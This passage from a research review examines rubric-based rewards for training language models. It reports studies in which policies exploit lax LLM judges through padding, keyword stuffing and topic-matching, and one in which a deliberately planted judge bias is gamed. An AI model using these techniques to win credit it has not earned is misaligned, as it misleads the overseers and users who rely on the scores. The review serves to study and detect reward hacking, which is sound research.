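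The constructed levels may also be a poor standard. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in only 55.7% of pairwise choices and 50.6% of rubric comparisons, so the levels may not reflect what the most senior lawyers value. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers differ in which issues they address, and rubrics are designed to detect that. Yang and colleagues also tested answers that were strong on some of the six qualities and weaker on others, but only with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Pairwise choices were still more accurate than rubric comparisons, at 58% compared with 45%.

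### How reliable marks can produce a bad ranking

A criterion that two answers both meet doesn't help anyone choose between them, even if every marker agrees that they meet it. Yang and colleagues compared the lawyers' marks for excellent and intermediate answers, one criterion at a time. The two answers earned the same points in 75.4% of comparisons. The excellent answer earned more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%.

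In the voting model from the theory section, this gives the average criterion an edge of 3.6 percentage points. The legal rubrics averaged about 13 criteria. If 13 equally weighted criteria of this quality made independent errors, the excellent answer would score higher only about 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

More markers wouldn't solve the problem. Lawyers' individual mistakes tend to cancel out when they choose between answers, but lawyers who all use the same rubric share its omissions, so averaging their scores only measures more precisely what the rubric rewards. In a sample of five rubrics, most of the criteria concerned qualities that the researchers had varied, mainly completeness. A lawyer could apply such a rubric faithfully and still give little credit for nuance or sound judgement.

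Penalties can also cancel out gains. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, average positive points rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3 across the three levels, but deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers scored lowest. Longer answers give a judge more material to penalise. If Claude's longer answers were padded, the rubrics arguably worked as they should. For the lawyers' own scores, removing the deductions made little difference.

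### How much would better rubrics help?

A defender of rubrics can reply that a poor ranking only shows that the criteria were poor. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences, covering chat, coding, science, safety and instruction following. Annotators who had not seen the answers wrote a rubric for each prompt, usually with four to six yes/no criteria. The table shows how often several judges chose the answer people preferred.

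| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. Some of the gain comes from how the researchers chose the pairs of answers. They kept prompts with many requirements, pairs in which the worse answer looked more impressive (at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident), and pairs in which flawed reasoning was easy to miss. This is why some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing, and the benefit on ordinary pairs is probably smaller.

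The choice of answer pairs may also explain why this study and *JudgmentBench* reached different conclusions about rubrics. Rubrics did well where the longer answer was often worse, and badly where it was almost always supposed to be better. A rubric that directs attention away from length would help in the first case and hurt in the second.

The human-written rubrics were better mainly because they included requirements that the model-written ones lacked. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to ask for the missing information. The model-written rubric instead checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that assumes a rate of 3% over one that asks. A policy trained on many such rubrics could learn to invent assumptions.

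Five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. Generating more rubrics did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when Zhang and colleagues increased the number it sampled from 4 to 32. Adding human criteria did help Gemini-3-Flash, whose accuracy rose from 75.4% with two per prompt to 85.3% with eight.

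These results seem to conflict with those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose physician-written rubrics trained a slightly worse policy than synthetic ones did. But the model that wrote their synthetic rubrics had a reference answer, while the models in *RubricBench* had only the prompt. Yang and colleagues note that the fields where synthetic rubrics have matched expert ones have unusually clean reference answers. Lawyers, by contrast, may disagree about the reference answer.

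Examples can help a model write better criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a method that shows the model human-written rubrics for similar prompts, which made its medical rubrics more like those of physicians. This similarity doesn't prove that the new rubrics rank answers well, though. Adding detail can also make rubrics worse. *SoK* cites a study in which agreement fell after a language model elaborated on human-written rubrics.

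Even with human-written rubrics, the best judges in *RubricBench* made the wrong choice about 15% of the time. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that an answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both answers failed an essential requirement, and the judge just counted how many of the other requirements each one met. These errors come from how the judge weighs the criteria, so better criteria can't prevent them.

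### Do experts prefer what rubric-trained models write?

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, tested research plans written by a model trained with rubric rewards. The model was Qwen3-30B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. Another model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria that a good plan for each goal should meet. A frozen copy of the original Qwen3-30B judged whether a plan met each criterion and checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward was the share of criteria met without violating a guideline, minus 1 if the final plan exceeded 750 words. The limit was needed because early versions of the trained model had learned to write much longer plans.

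The researchers then recruited 25 machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. For each of 100 research goals, three experts compared a plan from the trained model with one from the original model. The study took 225 hours. The table shows how often experts preferred the trained model's plan.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
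| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The overall win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This is good evidence that rubric training can produce answers experts find more useful, and the word limit makes it unlikely that length alone explains the result. Human readers also preferred fiction from a model trained with a rubric curriculum, with a win rate of 70.5%.

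The experts agreed that the trained model was better on average, but there is little sign that they agreed about which goals it did better on. The trained model won 31 of the 33 goals on which all three experts agreed. This is close to the roughly 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses we would expect if each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal.

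Goel and colleagues don't say in their description of the study whether the experts knew which model had written each plan. The comparison was also with the untrained model, so it doesn't show that a rubric works better than another reward, such as a single score from the same judge.

The trained model's plans lost on clarity and feasibility, even though the guidelines told the judge to check that plans were easy to understand and not needlessly complex. As plans grew more complicated during training, the judge gave them rising marks for cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model that played no part in the reward, gave them falling ones. This points to judge error rather than an incomplete rubric. The experts generally endorsed the rubrics, rating 84% of the extracted criteria as at least necessary for a good plan.

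### Changes that human studies can miss

The experts saw the trained model only as it was at step 100. Goel and colleagues chose that checkpoint because the judge's scores kept rising after about step 120 while Claude's no longer rose with them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the judge to score them too highly. The 70% win rate therefore applies to a checkpoint from before the clearest signs of reward hacking, and it doesn't show whether experts would have preferred the later plans. Comparing each additional checkpoint in the same way would take another 225 hours.

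Studies that measure judge error have a similar limitation. HealthBench's physician test and *RubricEval* used answers from models that had not trained against those judges. Training changes the answers, so a judge that agrees with experts at the start may agree with them much less by the end.

Stronger models can grade every checkpoint, but they may not judge as experts would. On the 100 research goals, GPT-5's overall preference matched the majority of experts 75.3% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4's matched it only 50.0% of the time. Goel and colleagues used Claude to decide when to stop training, but for that it graded with the rubric, which may be more reliable than its overall preference. They also trained a model on medical research goals. GPT-5 preferred that model's plans 60.7% of the time and Claude 28.5% of the time, and there was no human comparison for these goals.

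## Training runs re-graded by independent judges

In a May 2026 study, Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models grade a policy's answers at regular intervals during training, using the same rubrics as the judge that supplied the reward. The three models also compared answers from before and after training, this time without a rubric, to separate judge error from the effects of an incomplete rubric. Several of the study's authors, including Gunjal, had helped introduce rubric rewards in 2025.

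### How the study worked

The team trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using rubrics from RubricHub. Two copies trained on about 12,500 medical prompts and two on about 19,800 scientific ones. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for one copy and gpt-oss-120b for the other. All other settings were the same.

The re-grading panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained policy's answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, but it is much cheaper to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common. Even at 83% agreement in medicine, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of all criteria. The untrained policy met only about 29% of the medical criteria by weight, so roughly three in ten of GPT-4o-mini's credits were wrong before training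 began.

Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the current policy's answers to 300 test prompts per subject. It used the same rubrics, instructions and formula as the training judge. But its reference score counted a criterion as met only if all three members agreed, which lowers scores from the start.

### The exploitation rate

Training reward can rise because answers improve or because the policy finds errors in the judge. To tell these apart, the team looked at credit that the policy had only just started to earn. At each checkpoint $t$, they took the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

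$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{c \in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in C_t} w_c}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of newly credited criteria across all test prompts, $R_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
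| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel member thought the answer met. With the strong judge, the share was much lower and stayed roughly constant, but was always well above zero.

The 65% rate applies only to new credit, not to the total reward. It can rise even if the policy learns no new ways to earn false credit. A borderline criterion may lose its credit at one checkpoint and regain it at the next, which counts as new credit. Once real improvement stops, these reversals make up a larger share of new credit. But the rate excludes every criterion on which the panel was split, so it probably misses some errors.

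The reliability of these figures also depends on the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject. The panel members' macro F1 scores were between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. But gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel, and the panel's unanimous verdicts did no better. These results give no reason to trust the panel over gpt-oss-120b when they disagree, so some of the exploitation in the strong-judge runs may be panel error. The higher rates for GPT-4o-mini are more credible because it also agreed less with the experts.

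Those experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, not from a policy trained against a judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) needs no panel because it uses a task where a program can compute the correct verdict exactly. In every replication run, the policy earned less true reward when trained with a checker that gave too much credit than when trained on exact verdicts, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. The task is very different from medical advice, but the result supports the view that over-crediting harms the trained policy and isn't just a disagreement between models.

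### Real gains that stop early

Even the policies trained with the weak judge improved at first. The table shows the panel's score for the medical policy trained with that judge. It also shows both medical policies' scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, where GPT-4.1 graded the responses against physicians' criteria.

| Training step | Panel score, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
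|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 33.2 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 36.9 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 350 | 37.9 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 36.0 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell slightly, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The paper reports that the policy lost 25% of its earlier gain, but the paper's own scores imply 19%. The policy still finished more than 6 points above where it started. This gives some reassurance about the results of Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini both to train and to test their policies, because it shows that much of what a policy learns from this judge also earns credit from a better one. The gain was smaller in science, where the panel's score rose from 30.2 to a peak of 35.7, although GPT-4o-mini was giving far more credit.

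Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, report a worse outcome. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. In both cases the training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell overall, so using a newer small judge did not prevent the divergence. The training judge and the stronger judge also diverged in the untreated runs in *Rubric Dropout*.

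Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, on versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters. These larger policies earned higher scores from the panel but exploited the weak judge about as often as the smaller policy did, with exploitation rates that again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. The team did not repeat the strong-judge runs at these sizes, and even the 32-billion-parameter model is small compared with frontier models.

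### Three ways a judge gives too much credit

Across the four runs, the team collected 53,447 cases in which the panel unanimously rejected a criterion the training judge had credited. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The table illustrates each type with invented answers, all graded on the same RubricHub criterion. That criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood.

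| Error | Share of cases | Answer that a lax judge might credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| Supplying something the answer leaves unsaid | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy." |
| Accepting a related statement as the required one | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the blood in several ways." |

The first answer never mentions dilution. The anaemia answer gives no cause, but a judge familiar with the cause may treat it as stated. The last answer only matches the topic.

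The judge's most common specific error (33% of cases) was giving credit when a response met only one of two things a criterion required together. The judge's instructions explicitly prohibited this, so telling a model to enforce every part of a criterion doesn't ensure that it will.

Matching on topic alone accounted for another 21%. In a real example from Fan and Yoon, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule differs between regions. The rubric requires a question about where the patient lives. The answer contains only a remark that guidelines vary by region, with no schedule, yet the judge marks the requirement as met.

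Keyword stuffing exploits this kind of error. If a judge gives credit for mentioning a criterion's subject without making its point, a policy can earn reward by adding the right words to an answer. Those words may have to be fairly specific. In the editing experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a particular item raised the reward, but naming only its general topic barely changed it (−0.4 points). That experiment used a different judge, though, and GPT-4o-mini may give credit more easily.

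Fan and Yoon also tested directly whether credit depends on the content that should earn it. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met a given criterion, leaving general remarks in place. The judges still credited most of the criteria, 82.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 69.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general remarks, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. Some of the original answers may never have met the criterion, since they came from policies that were training against the judge, but crediting them would also be a judge error.

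In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges and hardly shifted during training. The team infers that the errors reflect limits of rubric grading in general rather than one model's weaknesses. That may be right, but the same two models described and sorted all the cases, which could make different judges' errors look more alike than they are. The classification also doesn't explain why the errors occur, and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* criticises the study for overlooking what makes judges vulnerable.

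### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble that needs no judge. They give the policy the rubric along with the prompt and have it write ten answers. Then they calculate how probable the same policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it. The average difference is the *self-internalization gap*:

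$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\,\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)\,\big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{rubric}}(o)$ is the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to answer $o$ when given the rubric, and $\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o)$ is the same average when it is given only the prompt. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy becomes more likely to write, from the prompt alone, the kind of answer it would write if given the rubric.

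Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training reward did not signal this peak. In the runs with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's best value lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. The difference is small because the weak-judge policies declined only slightly after their peak.

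In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical policy's answers 75 out of 100 when the policy could read the rubric. Without the rubric, no checkpoint of the weak-judge run scored above 38. The comparison shows how easily a policy can produce text that satisfies these criteria once it knows them, but it isn't a fair test of knowledge because the rubric gives the policy many of the facts it needs.

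The signal can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it measures only how close the policy has come to writing for the rubric. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the same panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric. Stopping training when rubric scores peak may also be far too late. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on physicians' criteria it had not trained on fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

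### Better with the rubric, worse without it

The team compared answers from the original model and the final medical policy trained with the strong judge on 500 prompts, looking for faults outside the rubric. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The judges were the same in both cases, so judge ability can't explain the reversal.

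Each judge read the pair in both orders, without the rubric, and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows the average ratings.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
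| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges separately found that completeness, which is what the rubrics reward most directly, was the only quality to improve.

The overall rating fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by about 1 point with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 with gpt-oss-120b. Judge error therefore seems to account for more than half of the decline. The best result came in science with the stronger judge, but even there the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original.

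The effect was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the same trained medical policy's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original's. Judges without the rubric preferred the original on 57% of the prompts where both methods of judging produced a winner, compared with 78% on the RubricHub prompts. Answers also grew less, by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8. The paper describes this as the same pattern, which is true of the effect's direction but not its size.

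### What the criteria pay for

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for those 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria accounted for 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones for 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the absence-based ones fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
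|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Correctness of the claims | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The policy improved most on disclaimers and mentions of topics, which take little medical knowledge. For example, a sentence advising the user to see a doctor fits almost any answer. The policy improved much less on specific statements, which carry half the weight but require the right fact. We would expect this pattern if training favours the points that are easiest to earn.

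The weights also mean that a policy loses few points by failing absence-based criteria. The original model earned about 4.4 points out of 100 from these criteria, and training added about 13.4 points from presence-based ones. The trained policy could have failed every absence-based criterion and still scored about 9 points higher than the original model. This imbalance was partly deliberate, since RubricHub's developers chose to leave penalties out.

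### How padding looks in practice

Rubrics with so few penalties reward padding, and in the strong-judge medical run the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a similar experiment. A user asks whether allergies can cause a cough and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model answers, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". It then lists emergency symptoms, signs off again, and explains seasonal allergies a second time in more detail. It names the same three antihistamines four times before the printed answer breaks off. But each repetition also adds something new that might match a rubric criterion, such as air filters, asthma inhalers or another drug.

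Padding can also introduce errors. In the same paper, a trained model correctly calculates the work done by a force around a circle as 2π. It then adds a "verification" step that wrongly describes the force as conservative, which would make the work zero. Its response mentions the conflict, explains it away and keeps the original answer.

Removing a judge's preference for length would not remove the reward for padding. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared two groups of short answers, one averaging about 230 characters and the other about 520. Six judges using rubrics gave the groups almost the same mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868. Within a single question, though, longer answers scored higher because they covered more criteria.

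Length also partly explains the fall in factual correctness, because longer answers contain more claims and so more false ones. Across checkpoints, the share of presence-based criteria that an answer met correlated with its number of claims (+0.44) and its number of false claims (+0.20). Its correlation with the proportion of claims that were false was about zero. The judges were told to rate factual correctness by counting errors, giving a 5 for one or two errors and a 1 for five or more. An answer twice as long could therefore get a lower rating even if its claims were just as reliable on average. Counting errors is reasonable for medical advice, where every false claim might do harm, but a lower rating doesn't mean that the policy's claims had become less reliable.

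These correlations can't establish that the criteria caused the padding. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each prompt's average to remove differences in difficulty, but length and presence-based scores both rose during training, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence on the mechanism is correlational.

### Replications and a dispute over the cause

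The result also held with other judges. Ryu and colleagues trained the same model on the same RubricHub prompts, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. The medical policy met 15.0 percentage points more of the presence-based criteria and 3.2 points fewer of the absence-based ones, close to the changes of +14.9 and −2.0 in the original study. Average response length rose from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. Judging without the rubric, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model on only 3.1% of medical prompts and 38.6% of scientific ones.

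They also tested whether the imbalance in weights was the cause by having a model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria. This barely helped. The policy's answers averaged 9,106 characters and won 8.5% of comparisons. Raising the weights strengthens existing prohibitions, but it doesn't add prohibitions on repetition or irrelevant detail to rubrics that lack them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal in medicine after training Qwen3-4B three times with different random seeds, but attributes it to the weighted sum rather than to missing criteria. In one case, a user writes only "My baby has a fever", and the trained policy replies with almost 11,000 characters. The reply fails both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

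To test this explanation, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the marks were combined. Grouping the criteria and giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met raised the score on the held-out physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Asking the judge for one overall rating based on the whole list raised it to 36.7. The method of combining marks therefore matters, but both scores were far below the untrained model's 54.1.

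Adding a missing requirement had an effect of similar size. The score rose to 34.2 when the researchers kept the weighted sum but added a criterion to every rubric requiring the answer to stay in scope and suit the person asking. This criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check, so some improvement was likely. The two explanations are compatible, because a weighted sum makes it easy to offset a failure that the rubric penalises, while an incomplete rubric leaves some failures unpenalised.

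Shorter answers don't rule out shortcuts, as *Health-SCORE* warns about its own results.

### How much depends on the preference for short answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also gave criteria to the judges who had no rubric. They told them to rate conciseness and relevance, look for padding, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These standards are sensible, but the faults they penalize are close to those of the trained policy.

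Results from Ryu and colleagues suggest that the wording of the judge's instructions matters a great deal. They judged several policies with Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and again with instructions from another paper. Two policies trained with modified rewards wrote answers of about 6,700 characters, nearly three times as long as the original model's. These policies won 20.7% and 14.3% of comparisons with the original model under the first set of instructions, but 88.6% and 65.2% under the second. Ryu and colleagues didn't test the policy trained with the standard rubric reward under the second set because it had done so badly under the first. Its answers were even longer, so it might have lost under the second set too, but these results don't show whether it would have.

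Judges can disagree even when given the same instructions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models compared answers from trained and untrained policies without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained policy, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
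| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The judges' verdicts agree on medicine and writing but conflict on science. The conflict seems to come from how the judges weigh redundancy against completeness, rather than from different readings of the answers. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded each criterion separately, it found that almost none of the trained policy's scientific answers avoided redundancy, but it still preferred them overall because they were more complete. GPT-5.6-luna gave more weight to the redundancy. Readers might disagree in the same way, since completeness may matter more to someone preparing a literature review than to a worried parent.

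The measured harm also depends on the judge. The medical policy's loss on the physicians' criteria was 8.2 points under a judge from the same family as that study's training judge and 28.1 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This gap supports Mahmoud and colleagues' decision to use a panel of judges from three companies, although those judges can still share a bias.

Their study also trained only one policy in each setting, so it can't show how much the results vary by chance. Across the three medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 65.7% preference for the untrained model had a spread of about 13 percentage points between seeds, which gives some idea of that variation. The large difference in the strong-judge medical run is unlikely to be due to chance, especially after two replications, but the smaller differences in science could be.

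Some evaluators now put an explicit price on length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) adjusts HealthBench scores with a formula that comes from a later version of the benchmark:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the original score and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. The constant $c$ subtracts 7.8 points out of 100 for each extra 1,000 characters on HealthBench's hard subset, and 2.9 points on HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' conversations.

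These two length penalties lead to opposite conclusions about the strong-judge medical policy. Its HealthBench score rose by 9.6 points while its answers grew by 1,377 characters. The higher penalty deducts 10.8 points for the added length, which leaves the policy slightly worse than it started. The lower penalty deducts 4.0 points, which leaves more than half of the gain. Neither penalty was set for this sample of prompts, and only patients and clinicians could say which is closer to the truth. Mahmoud and colleagues had experts check individual criteria but not overall preferences. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts favoured research plans from rubric-trained models, but the answers they read had a word limit.

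## Experiments that plant a known bias in the judge

Re-grading a training run can show that a policy earned credit it didn't deserve, but not why. Even a panel of stronger models can only estimate true quality, and the judge has several biases. If answers become longer, friendlier and more heavily formatted over the same 100 steps, any of these changes could explain a rise in reward, and so could better content. Researchers also don't know when the policy began exploiting the judge, so they can't tell whether a warning signal came early or late.

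*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment called CHERRL, which avoids these problems by adding a bias on purpose. It uses two judges. One grades each answer against the rubric in the usual way. The other checks only whether the answer has a single feature that the researchers have chosen to favour, such as a certain phrase. The policy trains on the combined score:

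$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot \text{bonus}$$

Here $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the first judge's score, from 0 to 1. The bonus is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bias and was 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy learns only from the total, but the researchers record both parts.

A bonus of 0.5 is very large. It would raise the strict judge's score for the unsafe answer to the bicarbonate question from 0.32 to 0.82, well above the safe answer's 0.49.

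The researchers planted four preferences, one at a time: certain words, blessing phrases (polite or reassuring closings), self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on prompts from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. Each dataset also had a control run without any bonus.

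The first judge is "unbiased" in the sense that it lacks the planted preference, but it is still an ordinary model that makes errors. Two of the researchers marked a sample of answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. That difference is small compared with a bonus of 0.5, but the two researchers helped build the environment, so they are not independent markers.

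### Dating the start of gaming

The researchers date the onset of gaming with two measurements at each training step $t$. The first is the average gap between the scores with and without the bonus:

$$G(t) = \text{mean}\big[J_{\text{biased}} - J_{\text{unbiased}}\big]$$

The second, $M(t)$, is the percentage of top-scoring answers (total of at least 0.99) that match text patterns typical of the favoured behaviour. Onset is the first step at which both measurements, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. Since any single threshold would be arbitrary, the researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and percentages from 15 to 30. They took the most common result as the onset and reported the full range.

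The gap equals $\alpha$ times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 means that 16% to 24% of answers earn it. Onset therefore marks when the favoured behaviour has become common. The paper's general definition of reward hacking also requires true quality to have stopped rising, but the onset measure doesn't check this.

Policies gamed the reward in six of the eight settings. The last column of the table shows how closely the behaviour was associated with good answers early in training.

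| Planted preference | Dataset | Onset step | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
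| Blessing phrases | VerInstruct | none | | |
| Three-part format | HealthBench | none | | |

In the word-preference and self-praise runs, the training reward kept climbing after gaming began, while the first judge's score levelled off or fell. In the two settings without gaming, the reward and the first judge's score stayed close together. The researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was too rare in those settings for the policy to find it in the time available. A model is unlikely to end an exact formatting task with a blessing, or to force a complex medical answer into three parts.

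### Which preferences a policy finds first

The odds ratio compares how often the favoured behaviour, $B$, occurs in successful answers, $T$, and in unsuccessful ones, $\neg T$:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\text{odds}(B \mid T)}{\text{odds}(B \mid \neg T)}$$

The odds are the share of answers that show the behaviour divided by the share that don't.

An answer counts as good if the first judge scores it above 0.5. The researchers calculated the ratio over the first 60 steps, before gaming began in any run. A ratio of 1 means the behaviour is equally common in good and bad answers. Self-praise on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.53, so the odds of finding it in a good answer were about half the odds of finding it in a bad one.

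The researchers conclude that policies find the judge's preference sooner when the favoured behaviour accompanies good answers rather than bad ones. The six runs broadly fit this, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the odds ratio and the onset step. But much of the pattern comes from the two self-praise runs, which have by far the lowest ratios and the latest onsets.

Reruns with other bonus sizes weaken the case. The researchers repeated the format runs on VerInstruct and the word runs on HealthBench with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 1.0, and calculated each odds ratio over both the first 30 and the first 60 steps. This gives six comparisons between the two preferences. In five of them the format preference had the higher odds ratio, so the policy should have found it sooner, but it found the format preference 183 to 210 steps later every time.

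The odds ratios also seem too close to 1 to explain delays of hundreds of steps. If half of the answers without self-praise are successful, an odds ratio of 0.53 implies that about 35% of the answers with self-praise are. That difference would probably offset only a small part of a 0.5 bonus.

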